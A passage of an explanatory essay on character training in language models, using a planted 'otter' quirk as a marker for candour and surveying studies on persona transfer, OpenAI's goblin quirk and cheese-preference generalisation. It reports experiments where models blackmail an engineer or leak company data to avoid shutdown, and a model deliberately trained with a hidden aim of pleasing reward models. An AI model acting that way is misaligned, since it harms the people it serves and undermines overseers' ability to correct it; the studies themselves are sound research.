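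The opposite error is to conclude from a vanished quirk that the value has gone too. Later training usually favours relevant replies, and comparing a tap washer to an otter is seldom relevant. Candour often helps the user, so the same training may preserve or strengthen it. A result from Baines and colleagues suggests how easily arbitrary habits fade. They midtrained models on "Python 4", an invented programming language with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then finetuned the models on programs that used four of the rules but not the other four. Models of every size followed the unused rules less and less as finetuning went on, even though most of the finetuning examples were in Python 4.

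The otter quirk could also outlast candour, because later training might reward the assistant for concealing its errors without discouraging the quirk. A developer should therefore test both traits after each stage of training, and put the control model through the same stages. If the control becomes just as candid without having been trained on the documents, later training probably produced the candour, even if the persona-trained model still has the otter quirk.

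## How widely the trait appears, and when it spreads too far

An otter comparison may be welcome in advice about a dripping tap, but a user who asks the same model to draft a complaint to a landlord probably doesn't want one in the letter. Developers usually want breadth across situations, so that the Assistant has the same character in its first reply, late in a long conversation and while repairing software on its own. They don't usually want the trait to spread across personas, which is leakage. More otters can therefore be good or bad news, depending on whose words the model is writing, and a developer should decide before testing where each trait belongs:

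| Whose words, and where | Otters | Candour about mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant, advising on a tap | Yes | Yes |
| The Assistant, after forty turns of chat | Yes | Yes |
| The Assistant, reporting on its own software repairs | Optional | Yes |
| A user, in a letter the Assistant drafts | No | The user decides |
| A villain in a story | No | Only if the plot needs it |

### Three stages of character training

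Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released a complete method for training a character and tried it on three small models. They trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, mathematical and loving ones, in three stages:

1. **Constitution.** The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. The humorous assistant, for example, is comfortable joking about its own imperfections.
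2. **Distillation.** A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answered the same prompts without it. Training on these pairs then made the first kind of answer more probable and the second less.
3. **Introspection.** The partly trained model wrote 10,000 pieces about itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides as the same persona. The researchers then finetuned it on all of them.

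The third stage adds details that are not in the constitution. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Such details are as arbitrary as a planted marker, but no developer chose them, so people may not think to look for them later.

Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the 11 personas had written a reply. They then gave the models 500 new prompts with an added instruction to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models given a persona only by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering vectors maintained the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and the trained models maintained it best on average. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply as usual, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue.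 Classifier scores were 0.66–0.84 after distillation alone and 0.86–0.95 after all three stages, where 1 is perfect.

### From chat to email

Both tests cover only chat. A 2026 replication ran ten of the personas as agents. Each model received a long system prompt listing its tools, then a task, and called tools until it sent an email. The same kind of classifier then predicted the persona from the body of the email. It scored 0.86–0.94 on ordinary chat replies, close to the original results, but only 0.29–0.55 on the emails.

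These scores are macro-F1. For each persona, precision (*P*) is the share of texts given that label that really came from the persona, and recall (*R*) is the share of the persona's texts that received the label. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the personas' F1 scores, so an easy persona doesn't count for more because it is more common. Suppose the poetic model writes 300 emails, and the classifier labels 100 emails as poetic, of which 60 are from the poetic model. Then *P* = 0.6, *R* = 0.2 and F1 = 0.3. Random guessing among 11 personas would give about 0.09, and the untrained models' emails scored roughly the same. The trained personas were therefore much fainter in the emails but still detectable.

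The models may have lost their personas, or the personas may have been harder to detect in emails. The classifier had learned from chat replies and had to pick one of the 11 personas every time. An email to a supplier also leaves little room for verse, and a nonchalant assistant's email might just be short. A follow-up experiment helps to separate these explanations. The models received no agent instructions and only had to draft an email. Most of the drop came from the agent set-up, and a smaller part came from the email format.

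The genre is therefore not the main explanation, but the agent set-up might have hidden a persona that was still there. A system prompt can bring out a different character, as the dismissive prompt did in *Story Imprinting*, and a page of tool instructions might do this by accident. Researchers could repeat the agent task with the constitution back in the system prompt. If the classifier still failed, it would probably be the wrong tool for these emails. They could also ask the model an ordinary question right after it sent the email. If the answer was sarcastic, the model had only left the sarcasm out of the email.

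Mentions of otters are easier to recognise than sarcasm in an unfamiliar genre. However, finding none in business emails would be just as ambiguous as finding no sarcasm, because a model with the quirk would show good judgement by leaving otters out.

Long conversations need a separate test, since "Tell me more" covers only two replies. *The Assistant Axis* describes a measure that doesn't depend on the wording of replies. The researchers recorded a model's activations while it played many characters, and defined an axis as the average difference between the default Assistant's activations and those of the other characters. In a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant end of this axis. A developer could count mentions of otters during the same conversation. The habit would seem to belong to the Assistant if the mentions became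 rarer as the model drifted, and to be more general if their rate stayed the same.

### From one topic to another

Topics are a simpler case, because the format stays the same. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, finetuned five models on examples of unsafe advice or of flattery about one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared on others. They converted each rate *p* into Φ⁻¹(*p*), the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. For each pair of topics, the results then lay close to a straight line:

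Φ⁻¹(*p*_new topic) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_training topic)

With the invented values α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a trait that appears in 50% of replies on the training topic would appear in 31% on the new one. If it appeared in 84% on the training topic, it would appear in 62% on the new one. Models from different families mostly followed the same line, but predictions for a model left out of the fit were much better for flattery (median *R*² of 0.94) than for unsafe advice (0.67).

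Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, reducing the spread of a trait mainly by teaching the trait less well. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers lowered the slope in all ten topic pairs. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference, and the trait was about as common on new topics as on the training topic.

A developer who had measured the rate of otter mentions in chats about plumbing might be able to predict the rate in chats about cooking. But a line fitted to this marker wouldn't necessarily hold for candour, because the two traits could have different slopes even if they came from the same documents.

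Sometimes only the subject of the training carries over, rather than the trait. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, models trained on good examples and models trained on bad ones both scored at least as well on every chat test as a model trained on neither. The researchers suggest that both sets made alignment more salient. A developer who compared only the model trained on good examples with the model trained on neither could have mistaken this effect for a good character that had generalised.

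### A cautious character and other people's money

The persona tests mostly concern manner. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, studied a trait that shows in choices. They wanted models to be cautious with their own resources, on the theory that a misaligned AI that dislikes risk would sooner accept payment for cooperating than gamble on a rebellion. Their constitutions define the degree of caution by a utility function for a gain of *x* dollars:

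*u*(*x*) = −e^(−0.01*x*)

A coin flip between $100 and nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−0.368) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.684, the same as a certain $38. The character therefore prefers a sure $40 to the flip. It still accepts some risk, choosing a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

For training, each model answered 960 open-ended questions, such as whether to risk a lab's only PCR machine on an ambitious project. A copy of the same model, with the constitution in its system prompt, scored every token, and training moved the first model's probabilities towards the copy's. The main tests instead offered a menu of gambles with exact odds, a format that the training questions never used. The table shows how often each model picked the option the cautious character would pick, before and after training on the constitution that worked best for it:

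| Model | Its own money | GPU hours | Lives saved | A user's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% → 53.7% | 36.7% → 54.0% | 39.3% → 32.7% | 45.3% → 54.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% → 39.3% | 28.8% → 43.3% | 28.4% → 28.0% | 32.4% → 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% → 85.6% | 18.7% → 75.2% | 16.0% → 32.0% | 23.3% → 57.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% → 90.5% | 23.3% → 81.3% | 14.7% → 14.7% | 21.3% → 26.0% |

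The content of the constitution mattered. As a control, Dhoot and colleagues trained the models on an unrelated character who looks after a small-town mineral collection, and the models' choices about money were close to what they had been before training.

In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to GPU hours. The two are fairly closely related in training, since the constitution mentions computing power and some training questions were about allocating it. The weak transfer to a user's money may be correct rather than a failure to generalize, because under the constitution the model should be cautious only with its own resources and follow the user's preferences with the user's. On that reading, Gemma-4-31B kept the trait within its intended scope, and the larger rise in Gemma-4-12B's caution with users' money is closer to leakage.

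The model families differed sharply in how much of the character they kept after training. With the constitution in the system prompt, all four models made the cautious choice 83–89% of the time, so the Qwen models could play the character, but they retained little of it after training. Lambert, who worked on the earlier 11 personas, had remarked in Interconnects that Qwen's personality is more rigid than Llama's or Gemma's and harder to edit. Another possible reason is that the LoRA add-ons left out Qwen's linear-attention layers, so training could adjust less of the network. A marker that training fails to instill in one family may still work well in another.

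Agent tasks gave a very different result from the emails. When the models had to act on their preference through a tool call, the two Qwen models made the cautious choice 97% and 100% of the time, up from 73% and 57% before training. The Gemma models reached 90% and 100%, up from 33% and 36%. One reason may be that a sixth of the training questions described agents. Another may be that these tasks required a decision about risk, whereas sending an email seldom requires sarcasm. The test had only 70 items, but its results are a good reason not to conclude from the emails that trained character disappears whenever a model uses tools.

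A trait can also become too strong within the right persona. When Dhoot and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B how much of a budget to put into a favourable gamble, it put in little or nothing every time, usually without any calculation. The intended character would have staked between 8% and 69%, depending on the gamble. The model's high scores on the menus did not reveal this excessive caution. Training also had an unintended effect on all four models, making them more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

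### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a quirk that nobody had planted but that spread through a commercial product. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in a check of the model's verbal tics. "Goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. The increases didn't seem alarming, but GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more often, usually in metaphors.

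The goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Its system prompt described a playful, wise and unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. To compare the rates per response, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

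Nerdy therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. As a marker, a goblin mention raised the odds that a response came from Nerdy by the same factor, from 1:39 to 2:1. A third of the mentions still came from other responses, because those were far more numerous. Some of these mentions were presumably legitimate, since people ask ChatGPT about fantasy games.

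The cause was a reward used during reinforcement learning, when OpenAI scored replies on how well they fitted the Nerdy personality. The investigators compared replies to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", so the subject of the task can't explain the difference in scores. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the replies that contained these words. Nobody had intended this, but the reward was meant to favor playful language, and mentions of goblins evidently scored as playful.

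OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as goblin mentions became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Suppose the rate with the prompt rose from one mention in 100 replies to three, while the rate without it rose from one in 7,800 to three. Replies with the prompt would still mention goblins 78 times as often, but both rates would have tripled. If the habit had belonged strictly to the Nerdy persona, the rate without the prompt should have stayed flat.

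A language model gives every possible next token a score, and adding a fixed amount to a rare token's score multiplies its probability by about the same factor in any context. Training may have produced this pattern simply by raising the score of "goblin" in every context, on top of the difference that the Nerdy prompt already made. The same could happen with otters. OpenAI doesn't identify the mechanism and reports no comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward.

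The habit also spread through reused text. The reward made the model mention goblins more often, and some of those outputs became examples for supervised finetuning, which made later models even more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI found many such examples in the finetuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

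Goblin mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 launched without it, but had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even without Nerdy. OpenAI instructed its coding tool, Codex, not to mention such creatures unless they were, as Gizmodo quotes it, "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". It also removed the reward for mentioning them and filtered creature words from the training data. The filter removes explicit mentions but would miss a hidden signal like the one that spread a preference for owls through lists of numbers.

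Rewarded behaviour doesn't always spread this way. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a model was rewarded for a behaviour only after a particular opening paragraph, and its training included contrasting cases. It then showed the behaviour in 96% of replies after that opening and under 1% of replies without it, though it also did so after similar openings.

### When the quirk outruns the persona

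How widely a quirk appears is not by itself evidence of how widely the persona behind it has spread. Anyone who treated mentions of goblins as a marker for the Nerdy persona would have concluded that GPT-5.5 had taken it on, although OpenAI never offered Nerdy in that model. Some of the persona may have spread too, since the reward favoured playful writing in general. OpenAI's published counts cover creature words but not Nerdy's other traits, such as its enthusiasm for the scientific method, so they don't show how much of the persona spread with the goblins.

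Training may also have changed how much the personas differ from one another. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes two possible effects of finetuning on harmful examples. The Assistant may shift towards a different character while the model's other personas stay intact, or the personas may become poorer and harder to tell apart. A quirk could leak in either case. If a pirate, a judge and a gruff plumber all mention otters after training, only the quirk has spread as long as they otherwise remain distinct, but the training has done wider damage if they have also started to sound alike.

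A developer with an otter-loving assistant can run into the same problem as OpenAI. Suppose that, after training on the documents, reinforcement learning rewards engaging replies, and the grader happens to give higher scores to replies that mention otters. Otters would then spread into every kind of writing, whether or not candour spread too. OpenAI's audit suggests a precaution. Before using the grader, the developer can compare its scores for replies to the same task with and without an otter.

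The developer could also give the character a second quirk, unrelated to otters, and check that the grader doesn't favour it. If otters appeared in the Assistant's repair notes but the second quirk didn't, the reward would be a likely reason the otters had spread further. If both appeared in the notes but not in the user's letter to the landlord, the developer would have better reason to think the character had carried over to the repair work, and could then check whether the Assistant admitted any bugs in its notes.

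## When neutral traits and values are learned as one character

A developer could test premise 3, that a model learns a character as a unit, by training on only part of the character. The model would first train on the documents about the candid assistant that likes otters, then on chats full of otter comparisons in which no mistake comes up. If the chats made the model more candid than the documents alone had, that would support the premise. Li and colleagues ran an experiment of this form, using cheese instead of otters.

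### Cream cheese and two sets of values

The experiment used chats in which the Assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Somebody might prefer these cheeses because they are cheap and easy to find, because they are American, or because they taste better. The chats are consistent with all three reasons, so they don't determine what else the model should prefer. The procedure was as follows:

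1. The researchers wrote two specifications of an assistant's character with the same cheese preferences. One based the preferences on affordability and the other on support for America.
2. They generated synthetic documents from each specification, and trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set.
3. They finetuned both copies on the same cheese chats.
4. They tested the models on other subjects. For affordability, these included art, transport and fashion. For support for America, they were political opinions, including economic and cultural ones.

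The model trained on the affordability documents consistently chose cheaper items, and the model trained on the pro-American documents agreed more often with pro-American positions. Both models were trained on the same cheese chats, so the chats can't explain why the models diverged. Other copies were trained on the documents and then on general chats that didn't mention cheese. They showed the values more weakly, which suggests that the cheese chats strengthened whichever value was in the documents. These results are averages over four training runs.

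The pro-American set, which Li and colleagues published, has 6,400 documents, including a review of Monterey Jack by "Llama, Meta's AI Assistant" and a newsletter for worried cheese importers. Of these, 1,600 cover what makes a cheese American and 1,400 set out the assistant's nationalistic philosophy. A model trained on this set has therefore been exposed to a lot of text about a patriotic assistant before it is trained on any cheese chats, which is why the copies without cheese training are an essential control.

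### How much the cheese adds

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, as closely as the published data and code allowed. They distinguish two ways in which a model could end up pro-American. The documents may have made it so by themselves, or the cheese chats may have had an effect that depended on the documents. Only the second would mean that a preference about cheese had brought a value with it. To measure it, let *T* be how strongly a model shows the value, and compare what the cheese chats add with and without the documents:

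*I* = [*T*(documents, cheese) − *T*(documents, no cheese)] − [*T*(no documents, cheese) − *T*(no documents, no cheese)]

Suppose the cheese chats raise the value from 0.60 to 0.75 in a model that has read the documents, and from 0.40 to 0.45 in one that hasn't. Then *I* = 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. The table gives the real results, with an asterisk where the 95% interval excludes zero:

| Model | *I* for affordability | *I* for support for America |
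|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160* |
| Gemma | 0.115* | 0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199* | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084* | 0.062* |

The effect is positive in seven of the twelve cases, though only marginally for Gemma and America, and no case is clearly negative. It also varies erratically between models. Llama, the family used in the original experiment, shows the largest effect for America and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo shows the reverse. Baines and colleagues find strong evidence that the documents shift the value by themselves, but only weak evidence that the cheese chats have an effect that depends on the documents. They describe the effects of such training at this scale as small and inconsistent, and ran each condition only once.

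Even a positive *I* doesn't always mean the cheese chats strengthened the value. OLMo was more pro-American with the documents alone than with both the documents and the cheese chats. Its *I* is positive only because the cheese chats lowered support for America more in the copy without the documents. A developer running the otter experiment should therefore calculate *I* and also check that the otter chats raised candour.

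### Three possible sources of a link

The documents supplied most of the link between cheese and values, but there are other ways in which a harmless trait might bring a value with it. A model may already associate the two from pretraining, or it may have learned that one particular character has both. For the otters, the possibilities look like this:

| Source of the link | How it could join otters to candour | How to remove it |
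|---|---|---|
| Prior association | Ordinary text already connects otters with honesty | Choose a different quirk |
| Explanation in the documents | The documents give a reason why a candid assistant would talk about otters | Describe both habits without the reason |
| Shared character | One assistant in the documents has both habits | Give the habits to different assistants |

Real cases can mix these sources. Even the cheeses were not entirely arbitrary, since cream cheese is usually cheaper than Brie and more American. A model could have learned both facts in pretraining, and the documents then determined which one mattered.

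### What ordinary text already connects

The clearest cases of prior association come from Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to answer as if it were living then, even on subjects unrelated to birds. No document explained that someone who uses old bird names will hold old opinions, but the model could have learned the association from pretraining, where the two occur in the same books.

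Another of their experiments trained a model on facts about a person's life, each harmless and true of many people. Together the facts fitted one historical figure, and the model took on that figure's persona, including views that none of the facts mentioned. According to the persona selection model, each fact shifted some probability towards the characters it fitted, until one character had most of the probability.

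Findings of this kind led Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, to predict that training a model to favour certain teams would also shift its political views. Terry finetuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South, using just under 100 one-line chats for each. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative. Both models then rated their agreement with nine political questions, chosen in advance, on a scale from 0 to 9.

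Finetuning changed the models' answers a lot, but not in the predicted way. The original model put over 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. The finetuned models spread theirs over more numbers, and often gave 0 for support of the US immigration enforcement agency, where the original gave 5. However, the coastal and Southern models mostly gave similar answers. Both moved towards supporting gun rights, usually a conservative position, and abortion, usually a liberal one.

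The two sets of chats differed only in their teams, so each model serves as a control for the other. The comparison gives no sign that a model trained on a region's teams also took on that region's politics. Both models sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, which someone who had trained only the Southern model might have mistaken for an effect of region.

Terry suggests that the chats may simply have taught the models to express opinions, which the original model usually said it didn't have. The models may also have become less coherent. When asked to explain a rating of 9 for abortion, the coastal model once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Training another copy on favourite colours would help show how much of the change was related to sport.

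Training a model on an opinion seems to shift its other views more readily than training it on a favourite team. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that finetuning on narrow and factually defensible stances produced models with extreme views on topics absent from the training data, including support for violent revolution. In ordinary text, a political stance is part of a larger set of views. A favourite team is weaker evidence of someone's other views, since people of all politics support the same team, and a hundred short chats may not be enough to bring out whatever connection exists.

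Matters of taste are not always safe either. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on unpopular aesthetic preferences made several models misbehave more broadly, and traced the effect to the preferences' unpopularity. This complicates the choice of a marker, because a good marker is rare, and many tastes are rare because people dislike them. If a model learned to admire something that most people find ugly, its conduct might get worse for reasons unrelated to the rest of its character. A fondness for otters is safer in this respect than a fondness for something most people find unpleasant.

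A developer can screen for such associations between neutral traits and values before training. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt for giving a language model a whole dataset and asking how training on it would change behaviour on unrelated requests. If the model predicted greater honesty from chats that contained only otters and plumbing, the developer would have reason to pick another animal. If it predicted only whimsy, that would be reassuring, though the model could still have missed an association.

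### Reasons given in the documents

When ordinary text doesn't connect two traits, documents can supply a reason for having both. The most elaborate example is a model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They wanted other researchers to practise finding a secret aim, so they gave the model the aim of pleasing reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. Synthetic documents described 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense.

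The researchers then trained the model to act on only some of the biases, and it acted on others as well. Adding chocolate to a recipe is about as arbitrary as mentioning an otter in plumbing advice, and pretraining gives no reason to expect it from a model that acts on some other invented bias. But the documents linked the biases by saying that reward models score them highly, so a model that had learned to seek high scores could work out the remaining habits from what it had read.

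*Diff Mining* (2026) identifies words that become more probable after finetuning. In this model they included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language that features in another of the biases) and "AI". The word "AI" fits the common theme of the biases, but its presence is weak evidence of a common aim, because the documents were all about AI and would probably have made the word more likely anyway.

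Training on documents about a set of rules has been less successful at extending a model's behaviour beyond its finetuning examples. The trading charter that Baines and colleagues used has seven clauses, and in one experiment their finetuning examples demonstrated only five of them. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time when it was also trained on documents about the whole charter, compared with 19% when it was trained on the examples alone. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank in both models when the researchers replaced documents showing those two clauses being applied with documents that only described them.

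One reason for the difference may be that the goal of pleasing reward models gives a motive for every bias, whereas obeying a clause about crew qualifications gives no motive for obeying another about registry rank. The model has to learn that the charter as a whole matters. A candid assistant that likes otters is closer to the charter case, because neither candor nor a liking for otters gives a reason for the other.

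Li and colleagues found larger benefits when their documents explained a principle that applied directly to the test. In that test, the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company information. The documents discussed why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The chats that followed were single exchanges with no tools or emails. The documents and chats together reduced harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Chats alone, with written-out reasoning, reduced it only to 48% and 14% respectively.

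Baines and colleagues reproduced this result closely, then showed that contradictory training examples could undo it. When they replaced 2% of the chat examples for Qwen2.5 with ones that contradicted the specification, harmful behaviour rose from 6% to 31%. The documents still helped, since the rate without them was 65%. When 20% of the examples were contradictory, the model trained on the documents behaved as badly as one trained on neither the documents nor the chats about the specification.

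### Does the reason itself matter?

These experiments don't show that the reason caused the result, because removing the documents also removes the description of the conduct. To examine this, Li and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the one with explanations. They measured how often a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify a harmful act. For Qwen2.5, the rate was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the extra detail and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations therefore seem to have some effect beyond making the specification longer.

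*It's Just a Small Weapon* found much less. It trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on constitutions that contained a preference for certain American cheeses, a preference for America, and rules about honesty, harm and cheating on evaluations. One constitution justified everything else as a way to support America. For instance, it valued honesty and harmlessness because they helped American AI earn the world's trust. Another constitution gave no reasons, and a third said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them.

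After character training, the models nearly always chose the listed cheese over a European one and an American company over a foreign one, which the original model rarely did. They also learned the reasons for these preferences. When asked to explain a choice, the model whose rules depended on America talked about American outcomes, and the one with assigned rules cited its constitution.

Later reinforcement learning, however, often weakened the preference for America, while the cheese preference mostly survived. No constitution consistently preserved its preferences better than the others. If the model had favoured the cheeses only because it favoured America, both preferences should have weakened together. The model could evidently give a reason for a preference even when the preference did not depend on that reason. Since the researchers had trained the cheese preference directly, it may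 not have depended on anything else by then.

The researchers ran character training only once for each constitution, which limits the comparison. National advantage is also a rather strained reason for honesty, and a better explanation might link the traits more firmly. Still, the result is a reason for caution about markers. A developer who inferred from the surviving preference for American cheeses that the preference for America had also survived would often have been wrong, even though the documents for one of these models explicitly derived the first preference from the second.

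### Traits that belong to one persona

Traits can also come together simply because the same character has them. The best available test is in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, where about a tenth of the pretraining documents contain short first-person reflections by the intended assistant. These reflections average 53 tokens and cite numbered articles of a constitution. The researchers trained the main models, which have 3 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens, then finetuned them on chats in which the assistant cites the same articles.

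For each of five articles, the researchers removed every chat that cited it, finetuned the model on the rest, and asked questions that called for the missing article. On average, the model still cited it at 21% of the usual rate. A control model with the same finetuning but no reflections in pretraining never cited it. In a smaller, earlier version of the experiment, Minder, Jiao and colleagues found citation rates between 4% and 41% for missing articles.

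The control model's zero is less impressive than it looks, because the model had never encountered the missing article and could hardly have guessed its number. The result does establish where the citations came from, which makes an article number quite similar to a planted quirk. Ordinary text doesn't connect a number like 6.2 with any value, so a model that cites it in the right place must have learned the connection from the reflections, though it can cite the article without following it.

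Moral dilemmas give better evidence about conduct. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. Neither the reflections nor the chats targeted these dilemmas. Models trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining chose the risky option less often than the control did. The difference was about 18 percentage points in the larger models but only about 2 in the smaller ones.

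This advantage appeared only when the finetuning chats resembled the persona from pretraining. When the researchers kept the same prompts but used ordinary answers from existing datasets, the model did not show the values in the dilemmas. Using the same symbol to introduce the assistant in both stages made little difference. The model seems to have needed to recognise the persona from how it talked.

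It also mattered that the reflections were presented as the assistant's own. In a test on the smaller models, the researchers rewrote them in the third person. The model still read the commentary, but its performance on questions about the constitution fell to nearly the level of the control. This fits the idea that a shared character links the traits, although changing the grammatical person may also change the text in other ways.

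*Story Imprinting* comes close to testing the same idea with an arbitrary quirk. In separate experiments, the Assistant picked up a habit and a moral belief from the kinds of character it resembled. But the habit and the belief came from different stories, so the results don't show whether learning a character's quirk makes a model more likely to adopt that character's beliefs. Researchers could find out by writing stories in which one kind of character has both a quirk and a moral belief, then finetuning on chats that show only the quirk.

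### Joining otters to candour

A truly arbitrary quirk has no prior association with the intended values, so any link between it and candour must come from an explanation in the documents or from both belonging to the same character. A small calculation shows how a shared character could be enough to create that link.

Suppose that, after the documents, the model gives a probability of 10% to the hypothesis that the Assistant is the one they describe, which is candid and mentions otters in half its replies. It gives 45% to some other candid assistant and 45% to an evasive one, both of which mention otters once in a thousand replies. The probability of candour is therefore 55%. After one otter comparison, Bayes' rule gives

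P(candid | otter) = (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.001) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99

No one made or admitted a mistake in the chat, but the mention of otters meant the character was almost certainly candid, because the only character likely to mention them was candid.

Finetuning doesn't have to work this way. It could fit the same chats by making every character more likely to mention otters. The comparison would then no longer favour the assistant in the documents, and candour would stay at 55%. Real training might do some of both. The weak and irregular effects in the cheese replication suggest that we shouldn't assume training will favour the documented assistant.

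To find out, the developer could prepare two sets of documents with the same habits in the same proportions. In the joined set, one assistant makes otter comparisons and admits its mistakes. In the split set, an assistant called Fern makes the comparisons and another called Alder admits mistakes. The developer would train models on each set, with and without the otter chats, and measure how often each model admits an error. If the otter chats increased these admissions after the joined set but not after the split set, the shared character would be the likely reason. Otherwise, the model would have learned two separate habits that appeared in the same documents.

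Explaining why the assistant has both the quirk and the value might strengthen the link between them, but it could make the quirk less useful as a marker. If the documents said that the assistant uses otters to make its own errors easier to understand, a candid model would have a reason to mention otters, and the quirk would no longer be neutral. Giving both traits a common origin might avoid this problem. The documents could say that the assistant picked up both habits from an engineer who compared everything to otters and never hid a mistake. Neither habit would then imply the other, but the model would have a reason to expect them together.

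## Whether uptake of a quirk predicts uptake of values

If a model learns a character as a unit, training runs that produce more otter comparisons should also produce more candour. This is a statistical version of premise 3. A developer could test it by training many models on documents about the same assistant, measuring both traits in each model, and checking whether they are correlated.

No published study appears to test whether uptake of a quirk predicts uptake of values. In *Story Imprinting*, models took on both the quirks and the moral priorities of characters from elite universities, but the quirks and priorities appeared in separate sets of stories. Other experiments measure how well models know a constitution, how one value affects others, or how a change of manner affects conduct. All of this is indirect evidence about whether quirks predict values.

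### Cheese, honesty and harm

*It's Just a Small Weapon* comes closest to a direct test. It used the preference for certain cheeses much as a developer would use a marker. The original model had no such preference, so any increase showed how strongly a trained model followed its constitution. The rules about honesty, harm and cheating were harder to track this way because the original model already partly followed them.

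All three character-trained models learned the cheese preference, but their conduct improved much less evenly. They cheated less on one set of simple tasks. Lying on an honesty test fell early in training, then returned almost to its original rate. Two of the three models behaved somewhat worse than the original model on a test where an AI agent can cause harm to get its way.

The difference between the quirk and the values grew when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers to certain requests. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82%. The character-trained models took longer to reach about the same rate, and they mostly kept their preference for the listed cheeses. The values in the constitution may have had little to do with the delay, since a model whose constitution left out the rule against harm took about as long.

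These results show that a model can keep a quirk after it has stopped following a rule from the same constitution. They don't show how often keeping the quirk and following the rule go together. All three models choose the right cheese nearly every time, so they differ too little to test whether a stronger preference for cheese goes with greater honesty.

### Knowing the constitution and resisting blackmail

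Kutasov and colleagues compared many more models. They trained a series of experimental Claude models on different mixes of documents about the constitution and gave them a small amount of ordinary chat training. They then tested the models' recall of facts about the constitution, their answers to open questions about values, and their behaviour in a story where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models that recalled more facts also did better on the open questions and blackmailed less. The researchers call the correlation high, without giving a coefficient, and take it as a sign that the models had not merely memorised the text.

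Recalling what a document contains is a little like showing a planted quirk, because neither is in itself good conduct. But the facts recalled here were about the values, so a model could use them to decide what to do. Knowing that an assistant likes otters doesn't help a model decide whether to blackmail anyone, so the correlation with good conduct could easily be weaker for a quirk than for recall.

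The models also differed in how many tokens of documents they had trained on, which the researchers' chart shows by colour. The researchers expect the trend to continue with larger corpora. More documents could improve recall and reduce blackmail without either affecting the other. Kutasov and colleagues also mention that reinforcement learning improved factual recall but not scores on the open-ended questions, which they can't fully explain.

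### Two traits with a common cause

Corpus size can be misleading, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a developer trains nine models on documents about the candid, otter-loving assistant, with three models at each of three corpus sizes. Each cell gives the share of replies that mention otters, then the share of its mistakes that the model admits.

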